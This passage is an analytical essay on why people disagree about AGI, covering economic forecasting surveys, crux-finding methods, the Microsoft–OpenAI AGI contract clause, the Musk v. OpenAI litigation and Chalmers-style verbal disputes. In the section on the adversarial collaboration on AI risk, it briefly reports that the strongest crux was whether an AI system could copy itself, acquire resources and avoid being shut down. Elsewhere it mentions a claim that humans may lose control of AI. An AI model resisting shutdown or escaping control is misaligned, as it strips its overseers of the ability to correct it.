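- **Rapid progress:** No freelance programmer can outperform AI. It can write a Pulitzer-calibre novel and negotiate the book contract, and robots can fix the plumbing while they do the dishes.

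An ability counted only if the system was about as reliable as people who do that work for a living and the computing cost no more than a suitable professional would earn in the same time. A bookkeeping program that needed $500 of computing to replace an hour of a bookkeeper's time would not qualify. The system did not have to be in use, so respondents had to judge for themselves how far regulation or habit would delay its adoption.

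On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14%. The table shows each group's median forecasts for the United States, with the forecasts under rapid progress in brackets. Labour-force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Group | Annual growth, 2025–2029 | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Labour-force participation, 2050 |
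|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (3.3%) | 2.5% (3.5%) | 58.3% (55%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% (3.7%) | 3% (5.3%) | 60% (54%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (3.7%) | 2.5% (4%) | 58.2% (54.6%) |
| Public | 2.4% (3.5%) | 2.8% (4.5%) | 60% (57.7%) |

None of these medians is close to the 30% growth that some writers on explosive growth discuss. In their written explanations, economists often pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity.

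Participation would fall somewhat even without AI, because the population is ageing. To estimate AI's share of the fall, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts of participation in 2050 under slow AI progress (59.2%) and rapid progress (55%). The difference of 4.2 percentage points equals about 11 million people in today's population, which they round to ten million lost jobs.

### Arrival or effects

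The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how fast AI will improve. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* explains why Acemoglu's estimate is so small while another economist considers growth of 18% a year, and its explanation also begins with a question about AI, namely which jobs it can automate.

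Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim by measuring variance, the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. They had asked each economist for a best guess, a low figure that the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. From these answers they estimated the probability each economist gave to every possible outcome. They then pooled these estimates into one distribution and divided its variance into four parts, treating slow and moderate progress as a single scenario.

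| Why the pooled forecasts vary | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure what would happen in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Economists expect different outcomes in the same scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Economists give the scenarios different probabilities | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from individual uncertainty, such as an economist thinking growth could be anywhere between 1% and 4%, rather than from disagreement between people. In economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, 16.1% of the variance comes from disagreement about growth within the same scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario is likely. The figures for AI experts are similar, at 14.3% and 0.5%. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about the effects of capable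 AI, not about how soon it will come.

The method can produce the opposite result. In a hypothetical example from Karger and colleagues, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%, while their growth forecasts for each scenario are fairly close. Disagreement about arrival then accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about effects for about 3%.

But a ratio of 16.1 to 0.3 makes the finding look more one-sided than it is, as the two pairs of forecasters show. Ana and Ben's disagreement about arrival has a score of 0.64, which is the squared difference between growth with and without rapid progress (4² = 16) times the variance of their two probabilities (0.2² = 0.04). Carla and Dev's disagreement about effects has a score of about 1.9, which is the variance of their growth forecasts under rapid progress (2.5² = 6.25) times the 30% chance of rapid progress. Their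 score is about three times as high, even though their overall forecasts are slightly closer together.

This happens because a disagreement about an unlikely scenario has little effect on an overall forecast, and the method only partly allows for that. Multiplying Carla and Dev's score by 30% a second time corrects for this and gives 0.56, a little less than Ana and Ben's 0.64.

We can make a similar rough correction to the survey results. Of the 16.1%, 5.6 points come from disagreement about growth after rapid progress. Multiplying this by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives about 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for disagreement about which scenario will happen. Disagreement about effects still contributes more, but less than three times as much.

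The other 10.5 points come from disagreement about economic growth if AI progress is slow or moderate. Some of this may have little to do with AI, since the economists also mentioned trade wars, climate change and an ageing population. Probably only a small part could be disagreement about the pace of AI, which isn't fully separated out because the calculation groups people who expect slow progress with people who expect moderate progress. The median economist expects 2% growth after slow progress and 2.6% after moderate progress, so two people who accepted those figures but disagreed about the pace could differ by at most 0.6 points.

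Karger and colleagues also compared economists who thought rapid progress relatively likely with those who thought it relatively unlikely. The first group expected slightly higher growth and lower participation, but the forecasts overlapped a great deal. A separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main survey, but made the same overall forecast of 2.5% growth. If the chance of rapid progress were a crux for most economists, doubling it would probably have changed the growth forecast. This is only weak evidence, since the two panels had different members.

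All of these results depend on who takes part. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If they all expected 3.3% growth after rapid progress and about 2.3% otherwise, raising the probability from 6.7% to 20% would raise a growth forecast by only 0.13 percentage points. If they expected 30% growth after rapid progress, the increase would be 3.7 points. The date of arrival could therefore be a major crux among people who expect explosive growth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the people in the industry with the most extreme views.

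"Effects" also covers several questions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reduces the debate about AI and jobs to two disputes. One is about how fast AI will improve and how far barriers will slow its adoption, and the other is about how many jobs it will create and how soon. The survey's scenarios separate AI's abilities from its adoption but group adoption with job creation under "effects". A future survey could separate those too by asking people to assume that AI is highly capable and that half of all firms use it for most of their office work.

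### When the same scenario means different things

A fixed scenario can largely replace an agreed definition. Someone who considers "AGI" a marketing term can still estimate how fast the economy would grow if AI could outperform every freelance programmer without costing more.

But people can also interpret the same scenario differently. The rapid scenario combines brilliant software with skilful robots, and Karger and colleagues told respondents to choose the best overall match if one developed faster than the other. Respondents whose written explanations departed from the scenario descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. If one economist imagines robots that can fix the plumbing and another doesn't, they will expect different numbers of plumbers to keep their jobs. This would appear in the calculation as disagreement about the effects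 of AI, although the two might agree if they had the same robots in mind.

Karger and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the variance, because respondents tended to depart from the descriptions in the same direction. They also note that two people can agree on what a scenario says but imagine different amounts of progress. One may imagine AI that only just qualifies as rapid progress, and the other AI far beyond that. Asking separately about software and robots would solve the first problem but not the second.

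The survey also asked about each scenario's likelihood indirectly, by asking for the chance that a panel of experts, looking back at the end of 2030, would choose that scenario more often than the others. This gives the question a definite answer. But if AI can write prize-winning novels by then and still can't unload a dishwasher, the answer will depend partly on how the experts apply the labels.

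An earlier version of the question asked the panel that later answered the shorter survey what percentage of experts would choose each scenario. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, which announced that panel, objected to treating the answers as probabilities. The reader argued that if a model predicts a candidate will get 55% of the vote, her chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, but it certainly isn't 55%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, changed the wording of its report in response.

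A change of wording can also move forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance of AI outperforming people at every task. When the question was about doing every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the median was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, a machine that is better and cheaper at every task should also be so at every occupation, and the second date should not be later.

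Perhaps "every task" makes people think of separate problems, while "every occupation" makes them think of a surgeon or a judge. Whatever the reason, someone who quotes 2047 and someone who quotes 2116 may seem to disagree enormously even if they would give similar answers to the same question. It helps to check that two forecasts answer the same question before looking for the source of the disagreement.

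### How much an answer would change someone's mind

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier attempt to measure cruxes, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in the spring of 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree investigate the disagreement together. The 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would, by 2100, cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. Eleven participants, all specialists, were very concerned about this. The other 11 were sceptics, including nine superforecasters.

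The concerned participants and the sceptics were almost certainly using the same definition of "collapse", which required a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, or fewer than a million people, for at least a million years. But after eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the median concerned participant still put the risk at 20%, down from 25%, while the median sceptic put it at 0.12%, up from 0.10%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably didn't cause the gap.

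The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked these questions by *value of information*, the expected change in a person's belief from learning the answer. In one of their examples, a concerned participant thinks the risk of catastrophe is 25% and that a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happened, she would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it didn't, she would raise it to 29.7%. Learning the answer would therefore change her estimate by an average of 7.5 percentage points (20% of 18.8 plus 80% of 4.7).

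A question can be highly informative for both sides without bringing them closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also measured *value of discrimination*, which is how much the answer is expected to change the gap between two people's forecasts. They call a question a convergent crux if the gap is expected to shrink and a divergent crux if it is expected to grow. Whether AI progress is rapid is a convergent crux for Ana and Ben, because their forecasts would match either way. For Carla and Dev it is neither. Their gap would grow from 1.5 points to five if progress was rapid and disappear if it wasn't, so with a 30% chance of rapid progress the expected gap is still 1.5 points.

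The best convergent crux was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%. People often argue about AI's near-term economic effects and many advances in its abilities, but these were weak cruxes.

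One reason is that the two groups needed different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about research on aligning AI with human aims, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Good news about alignment might therefore reassure the concerned participants without changing the sceptics' views.

The groups also agreed about something close to AGI. The median probability they gave that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Settling whether AI will outperform people at most cognitive work this century would therefore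 have done very little to settle the argument about catastrophe.

Some of that 405-year difference could still be verbal. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people followed the advice of AI systems that served their interests, or if people gradually became AIs themselves. Participants who answered these questions differently could give very different dates for the same future.

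It is not unusual for adversarial collaborations to leave people unconvinced. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one on whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave complicated answers. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory works.

### A disagreement about one probability

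In a more recent example, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios for the future of AI. They agreed about more than Patel had expected. By his summary, they mainly disagreed about the probability that, before 2029, an explosion in AI progress would produce systems more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and Erdil at around 20%.

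Erdil traced the difference to the idea of a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems become better at AI research while the supply of computing power stays fixed. They find ways to use the same chips more efficiently, which produces better AI systems, which find further improvements. If this loop continued long enough, it could produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence justified only a 10% to 20% chance of this in the next three years. Kokotajlo expected companies to fully automate AI research soon, thought this was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, and thought progress would then probably accelerate a great deal.

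Neither man needed a definition of AGI to say this. They could disagree about whether Astra counts as AGI without changing either probability. They should still check that they are estimating the chance of the same event, because Patel's summary is about AI being better than any expert before 2029, while Erdil's own figure is about a feedback loop over three years. AI could surpass every expert without compressing ten years of progress into six months.

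The conversation did clear up one misunderstanding. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that he did not think so. He claimed that people would probably lose control of AI unless its developers slowed down substantially. Someone who expects them to slow down could accept that claim and still be fairly optimistic.

A second crux, which Patel identified, is how well future AI systems will treat people and how much evidence current systems provide by mostly seeming nice. This question is about effects and would remain even if Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed about the date.

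Waiting until 2029 would not settle whose forecast was better, because both allowed for either outcome. Suppose an observer starts out thinking 20% and 50% are equally likely to be the right probability. She should become about 71% confident in the higher figure if the explosion happens (0.5 ÷ 0.7), but only about 62% confident in the lower one if it doesn't (0.8 ÷ 1.3).

Kokotajlo's forecast about AI research offers an earlier test. If people are still doing much of that research at the end of 2027, he will have a reason to lower his estimate. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, will have learned much less.

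## When it is a mistake to dismiss a dispute as verbal

Erdil and Kokotajlo could leave "AGI" out of their argument because nothing they disagreed about depended on the word. Microsoft and OpenAI could not do that for nearly seven years, because they had put the word in a contract. A dispute between them over whether AGI had arrived might have been about words and still have mattered, since the contract's effect depended on the answer.

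Dismissing a dispute as verbal can also be a mistake when the parties are arguing about how everyone should use the word "AGI", or about something so basic that no simpler words can express it. The words that replaced "AGI" may also be ambiguous, or the parties may seem to agree while meaning different things.

### When money or rights depend on the word

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts that when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI offered to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The contract became public years later as a trial exhibit. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, the source of AGI(work).

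OpenAI's board had the right to decide when the company had attained AGI, as Fortune (2024) reported, and Microsoft's licence did not cover anything the board classified as AGI. OpenAI could therefore have cut off its largest partner from new technology by calling that technology AGI. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

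The companies later tried a more measurable test. Willison quotes a report that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A system could pass this test and fail the original one, or the reverse. A program that only chose advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a system that outperformed most workers might earn much less if competitors sold something similar for almost nothing.

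In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Six months later, Microsoft (2026) announced terms that relied on dates instead.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
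| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud | Until AGI | Ended |

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at roughly 20% of OpenAI's revenue. At that rate, Microsoft would receive about $2 billion of every $10 billion OpenAI took in before the panel verified AGI, and nothing from later revenue. Yet nobody had explained which definition of AGI the panel would use.

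The April announcement, which OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* repeats, does not mention AGI. It promises payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison inferred from this that the AGI clause was no longer in force. Brockman's September remark that the term no longer had any effect under the contract supports his inference. In effect, the two companies applied the method of elimination to their agreement by removing the disputed word and writing down what they wanted to happen in 2030 and 2032.

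The change also meant that announcing AGI had fewer contractual consequences. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI in February 2026, the declaration would have gone to the panel, whose decision could have affected the payments and research rights. By September, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without affecting either.

In *Complaint*, Elon Musk (2024), who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competing company, asked a court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and that Microsoft therefore had no right to it. His evidence included GPT-4's score in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam and its 77% on an exam for advanced sommeliers. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had called GPT-4 an early but incomplete version of AGI.

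Musk defined AGI as a machine "having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human", which is closest to AGI(breadth). OpenAI's *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024) denied that GPT-4 met even this definition. Under the definition in the 2019 contract, GPT-4 would have had to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a high score on a wine exam is poor evidence of that. A judge would have had to decide which definition governed the licence before deciding what the exam results proved. The judge would also have had to consider the board's right to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI. Musk acknowledged that right but argued that the new board could not make the decision independently.

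Musk dropped the case a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, so no judge decided whether GPT-4 was AGI. He then sued in federal court and asked for a ruling on whether GPT-4 and several later models were AGI, as a passage reproduced by legalpdf in *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* shows. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers postponed some of his claims and let others go ahead. The claims she ruled on in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025) were about contracts, fraud and charitable trust, and she did not have to decide whether any model was AGI. At the trial in 2026 she told jurors that "this isn't a technical case", as The Information reported.

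The jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026), so people who cite the verdict as a ruling that GPT-4 was not AGI are mistaken. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but DW reported that the judge thought an appeal might be difficult because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact.

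A dispute can be verbal without being merely verbal if something else depends on its outcome. Chalmers illustrates this with a Monty Python sketch in which a man has paid five pounds for an argument. He complains that he is getting mere contradiction, and the other man disagrees. They may be having a verbal dispute about what counts as an argument, but its outcome determines whether the customer has got what he paid for. Similarly, if there were a prize for proving that the man goes round the squirrel, the dispute over "goes round" would determine whether anyone had won it.

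The AGI clause was more complicated than the prize. Even with a definition, the panel would still have had to test whether a system outperformed people at most paid work, which might have taken months.

It is a mistake to dismiss a dispute as verbal if somebody would gain or lose money, rights or legal protection when only the label changed and every fact about the system stayed the same. The people in the dispute should then find the document that gives the label this effect, and ask whose definition applies and who has the authority to decide. If they can still change the document, they may do better to replace the word, as Microsoft and OpenAI did.

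### When people are arguing about how to use the word

Sports fans have argued about whether the racehorse Secretariat was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century, although no contract depends on the answer. They agree that he was a horse and agree on how fast he ran, but disagree about whether "athlete" should cover animals. Perhaps this is because they disagree about whether a horse deserves the kind of honour given to a champion runner.

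The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*, an argument about how a word should be used that is carried out by using the word. When one fan says "Secretariat was a great athlete" and the other says "No, he wasn't", each is promoting a way of using "athlete", though neither has to discuss the word explicitly. Both may be right by their own usage, but Plunkett and Sundell hold that they still disagree, because they want other people to do incompatible things.

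Pluto is a more serious example. In 2006, the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded it. Astronomers who agreed about Pluto's size and orbit could still disagree about whether to choose the definition most useful to science or to respect tradition. Chalmers mentions both considerations, but his method sets them aside. That is sensible for someone who wants to learn about Pluto, though a textbook writer still has to decide how many planets to list.

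Chalmers uses the phrase "the ethics of terminology" for questions about how we ought to use words. These questions matter most for words that carry approval or blame. A philosopher can distinguish several senses of "torture", but if the public comes to call an interrogation method torture, people will think worse of those who use it. The choice of word therefore matters to a prisoner's lawyer even when everyone agrees about what the guards did.

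Agreeing on a definition in advance doesn't help much here. Cohnitz discusses the philosopher Jeffrey Goodman's point that people trying to find out what a term such as "free will" means can't begin by stipulating the answer. Similarly, if Brockman and Marcus are arguing about which systems deserve to be called AGI, a moderator who makes them both adopt AGI(work) only postpones the argument.

The best case for calling current systems AGI is that governments and the public need to know that something important has changed. For decades, people used the term to distinguish general systems from programs that did one job, and today's systems are clearly general in that sense. If people raise the standard whenever a system comes close, AGI will always seem to be a few years away, and a minister who plans to act when it arrives will keep waiting, even though agents may already be doing a large share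 of the work at the companies she hopes to regulate.

The best case against calling current systems AGI is that listeners will draw false conclusions from the label. A hospital manager who hears that a system is AGI may assume that it will remember what a doctor taught it last month and say when it isn't sure of a diagnosis. Current systems often do neither. Quattrociocchi and colleagues fear mistakes of this kind, and the companies that would profit from such mistakes have the strongest commercial reasons to use the word. If "AGI" means what we already have, we will also need another name for a system that can do nearly all of our work.

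Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), a Chinese essay, suggests watching for a different threshold, the point at which organisations can no longer function without AI. A system could become indispensable to banks and hospitals without ever passing a recognised test of AGI, while another could pass every test and go unused outside the laboratory. A banking regulator would probably care more about the first system and a computer scientist about the second, so they might reasonably want different words, or to use the same word differently.

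The case against the term "AGI" seems stronger when people use it without explanation, because listeners can't tell which of several definitions they mean. A minister would learn more from hearing that an agent can finish about half of a set of week-long software tasks than from hearing that AGI has arrived. A supporter of the term could reply that nobody remembers such sentences, and that a single alarming word gets more attention. That may be true, but the attention could easily go to the wrong problem, such as robots taking over hospitals when the immediate danger is a confident misdiagnosis.

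People are probably negotiating over how to use a word if they keep arguing after each understands the other's definition and accepts that the other uses the word that way. Their reasons also shift from what Astra can do to what investors, voters or patients will think. The remedy is to ask the question explicitly, such as whether newspapers should describe Astra as AGI. Two people could then agree that scientists may use the word with a stated definition but that advertisements should avoid it.

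### When no simpler words are available

The method of elimination relies on having other words for the disagreement. Chalmers imagines a language with only one moral term, "good". If two speakers disagree over whether a war is good and then ban that word, they can no longer state their disagreement, but that does not make it verbal. He calls this lack of other words *vocabulary exhaustion*.

English has other moral words, such as "right", "ought" and "deserve". But if we banned all of those too, two people who agreed about every consequence of the war could not express their moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks this happens only with especially primitive concepts, which he calls *bedrock concepts*. A real dispute about a bedrock concept cannot be restated in simpler terms.

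People can disagree about which concepts are bedrock. In the free will debate, some philosophers may treat moral responsibility as bedrock, while Chalmers suggests that a few others may treat freedom itself that way. In disputes about AGI, the main candidates are intelligence, understanding and consciousness.

"Intelligence" is the weakest candidate. Chen and colleagues could state most of their disagreement with their critics without using the word, and if the two sides settled that part, it is hard to see what else they would need to know about the systems. Feser is an exception, since no performance would persuade him. He may treat intelligence as basic, or he may mean that the system lacks something else, such as understanding.

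"Understanding" is harder to replace. Suppose a model answers every question about a tenancy agreement correctly and identifies a contradiction between two clauses. Two people agree about this but disagree about whether the model understands the agreement. A *functionalist* thinks a mental state is defined by its role, including its causes and effects. On this view, a system that can explain the agreement, apply it to new cases and correct its own misreadings understands it, or at least does if its internal workings are of the right kind.

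A *realist* here is someone who thinks a system could do all of this and still lack understanding. The philosopher John Searle defended a view like this in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following English instructions for arranging Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions and receive perfect answers, but the man doesn't understand a word of either.

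We can ask what the man in the Chinese room is missing. If the problem is that he couldn't use his Chinese to order lunch, he lacks an ability, and we can test whether a model has it. If the problem is that he only follows a rule book, the dispute is about how he produces his answers, and researchers can check whether a model produces its answers in a similar way. If the problem is that he never has the experience of grasping what a sentence means, the dispute is about consciousness. "Understanding" would be bedrock only for someone who rejected all of these explanations and still insisted that something was missing.

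Disputes over consciousness are the strongest candidates for ones that should not be dismissed as verbal. Suppose two people watch a robot trap its hand in a door. They agree that it pulls the hand away, reports the damage and avoids the door from then on, and they agree about what happens in every circuit. But one thinks the robot is in pain, and the other thinks it feels nothing. If they ban "pain", "feel", "experience" and "conscious", they may have no way to state their disagreement.

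A functionalist would say that the two people now disagree only about which of the robot's internal states should be called "pain". A realist would say that the robot either feels something or doesn't, and that the two people mean the same thing by "pain" but disagree about whether the robot feels it. Chalmers is best known for defending the realist view of consciousness, which gives him a reason to allow for bedrock concepts. But one can accept this exception without sharing his view.

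Anyone who dismisses the argument about the robot as verbal has already assumed functionalism, so the dismissal can't be evidence for it. The realist can't treat the lack of other words for stating the disagreement as proof either, because people also run out of words when they have nothing left to disagree about. But the answer seems to matter more for the robot than for the squirrel. If the robot feels pain, people may have a duty not to slam doors on it, whereas nobody would treat the squirrel differently after learning what "go round" means. This is a good reason to take the dispute about consciousness seriously, although it doesn't show that the realist is right.

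A dispute may have reached bedrock when every replacement for the banned word is a near-synonym and both sides still think the answer matters. Banning more words won't help then, but the two sides can look for arguments about the concept itself and check whether it affects their original question. None of the five definitions of AGI requires consciousness, so people who use them can leave open whether a machine is conscious. Someone who thinks a machine without experience can't be intelligent will have to keep arguing about it.

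### When the ambiguity has only moved

Sometimes the words that replace "AGI" are ambiguous too. "Continual learning" and "autonomy" each cover several different abilities, and even plain phrases can have more than one meaning. Suppose two managers agree to stop arguing about AGI and ask whether an agent can process insurance claims without help. One counts looking something up in the company manual as help, and the other counts only questions to staff. They could read the same record of the agent's work and still disagree about whether it had help.

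The usual remedy is to ban the new phrase too. The managers can stop defining terms once they both know what result would count as success, such as 95 correct decisions out of 100 with the manual available and nobody answering questions.

People can also define a term differently and still have the same concept. Cohnitz imagines two people who both use "bachelor" for unmarried men but define it badly. One thinks it means any man, and the other thinks it means any unmarried person. If they considered a married man and an unmarried woman, they would find that neither of them calls either one a bachelor, so they had the same concept despite their definitions.

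People who define AGI differently may be in the same position. Suppose one favours AGI(work) and the other AGI(profile), and both imagine a system that does most paid work well but forgets each day's events overnight. If both say it isn't AGI, the first person's definition left out something he cares about, and their disagreement about Astra may be less verbal than it looked. An observer who compared only their definitions would have dismissed the disagreement too soon.

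People may also seem to agree when they don't. In what Chalmers calls verbal agreement, two people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. This is easier to miss than a verbal dispute, since people who agree rarely ask each other what they mean.

Brockman and Agüera y Arcas both say that AGI has arrived, but Agüera y Arcas dates its arrival to the first large language models, and Brockman to about the time of Astra. So Agüera y Arcas would say that GPT-4 was already AGI, and Brockman would probably say that it wasn't. Huang also says that AGI has arrived, but without a definition we can't tell whose view is closer to his.

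The Chinese essay in Huxiu is another example. It introduces Musk, Brockman and Huang as three people who said publicly, within days of each other, that AGI had arrived. But the essay also reports that Musk had predicted AI would be able to do all digital work by the end of 2027. Someone could make that prediction about next year and still think AGI hasn't arrived yet.

People who deny that AGI has arrived can have the same problem. Marcus and Feser both deny it, but if Astra's successors completed all ten of Marcus's tasks, only Marcus would have a reason to change his mind, and the two might then discover that they had never agreed.

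People can agree that AGI has arrived while meaning different things by it, and the misunderstanding can be expensive. Suppose two directors of an insurance company vote to reorganise it because AGI has arrived. One expects software that drafts letters for the staff to check, and the other expects software that replaces the claims department. They will probably discover the difference when they discuss the budget. They could have discovered it before the vote by asking each other when AGI arrived and which earlier system only just failed to qualify.

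### A checklist

These questions can help to judge whether someone was right to call a dispute about AGI merely verbal:

1. Whose dispute is it? A verdict about Brockman and Marcus may not apply to Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel.
2. Did the parties apply their definitions to particular systems, including imaginary ones, to check that they meant what they said?
3. Without "AGI" and its synonyms, do they expect the same results from the same tests?
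4. Have they checked the replacement words for ambiguity, and does each side accept the new wording as a fair statement of its view?
5. Would anyone gain or lose money, rights or protection if the word applied?
6. Are they really arguing about how other people should use the word?
7. Could they be disagreeing about something basic, such as whether a system feels anything?
8. If they now seem to agree, do they also agree about when AGI arrived, or what would have to happen before it did?
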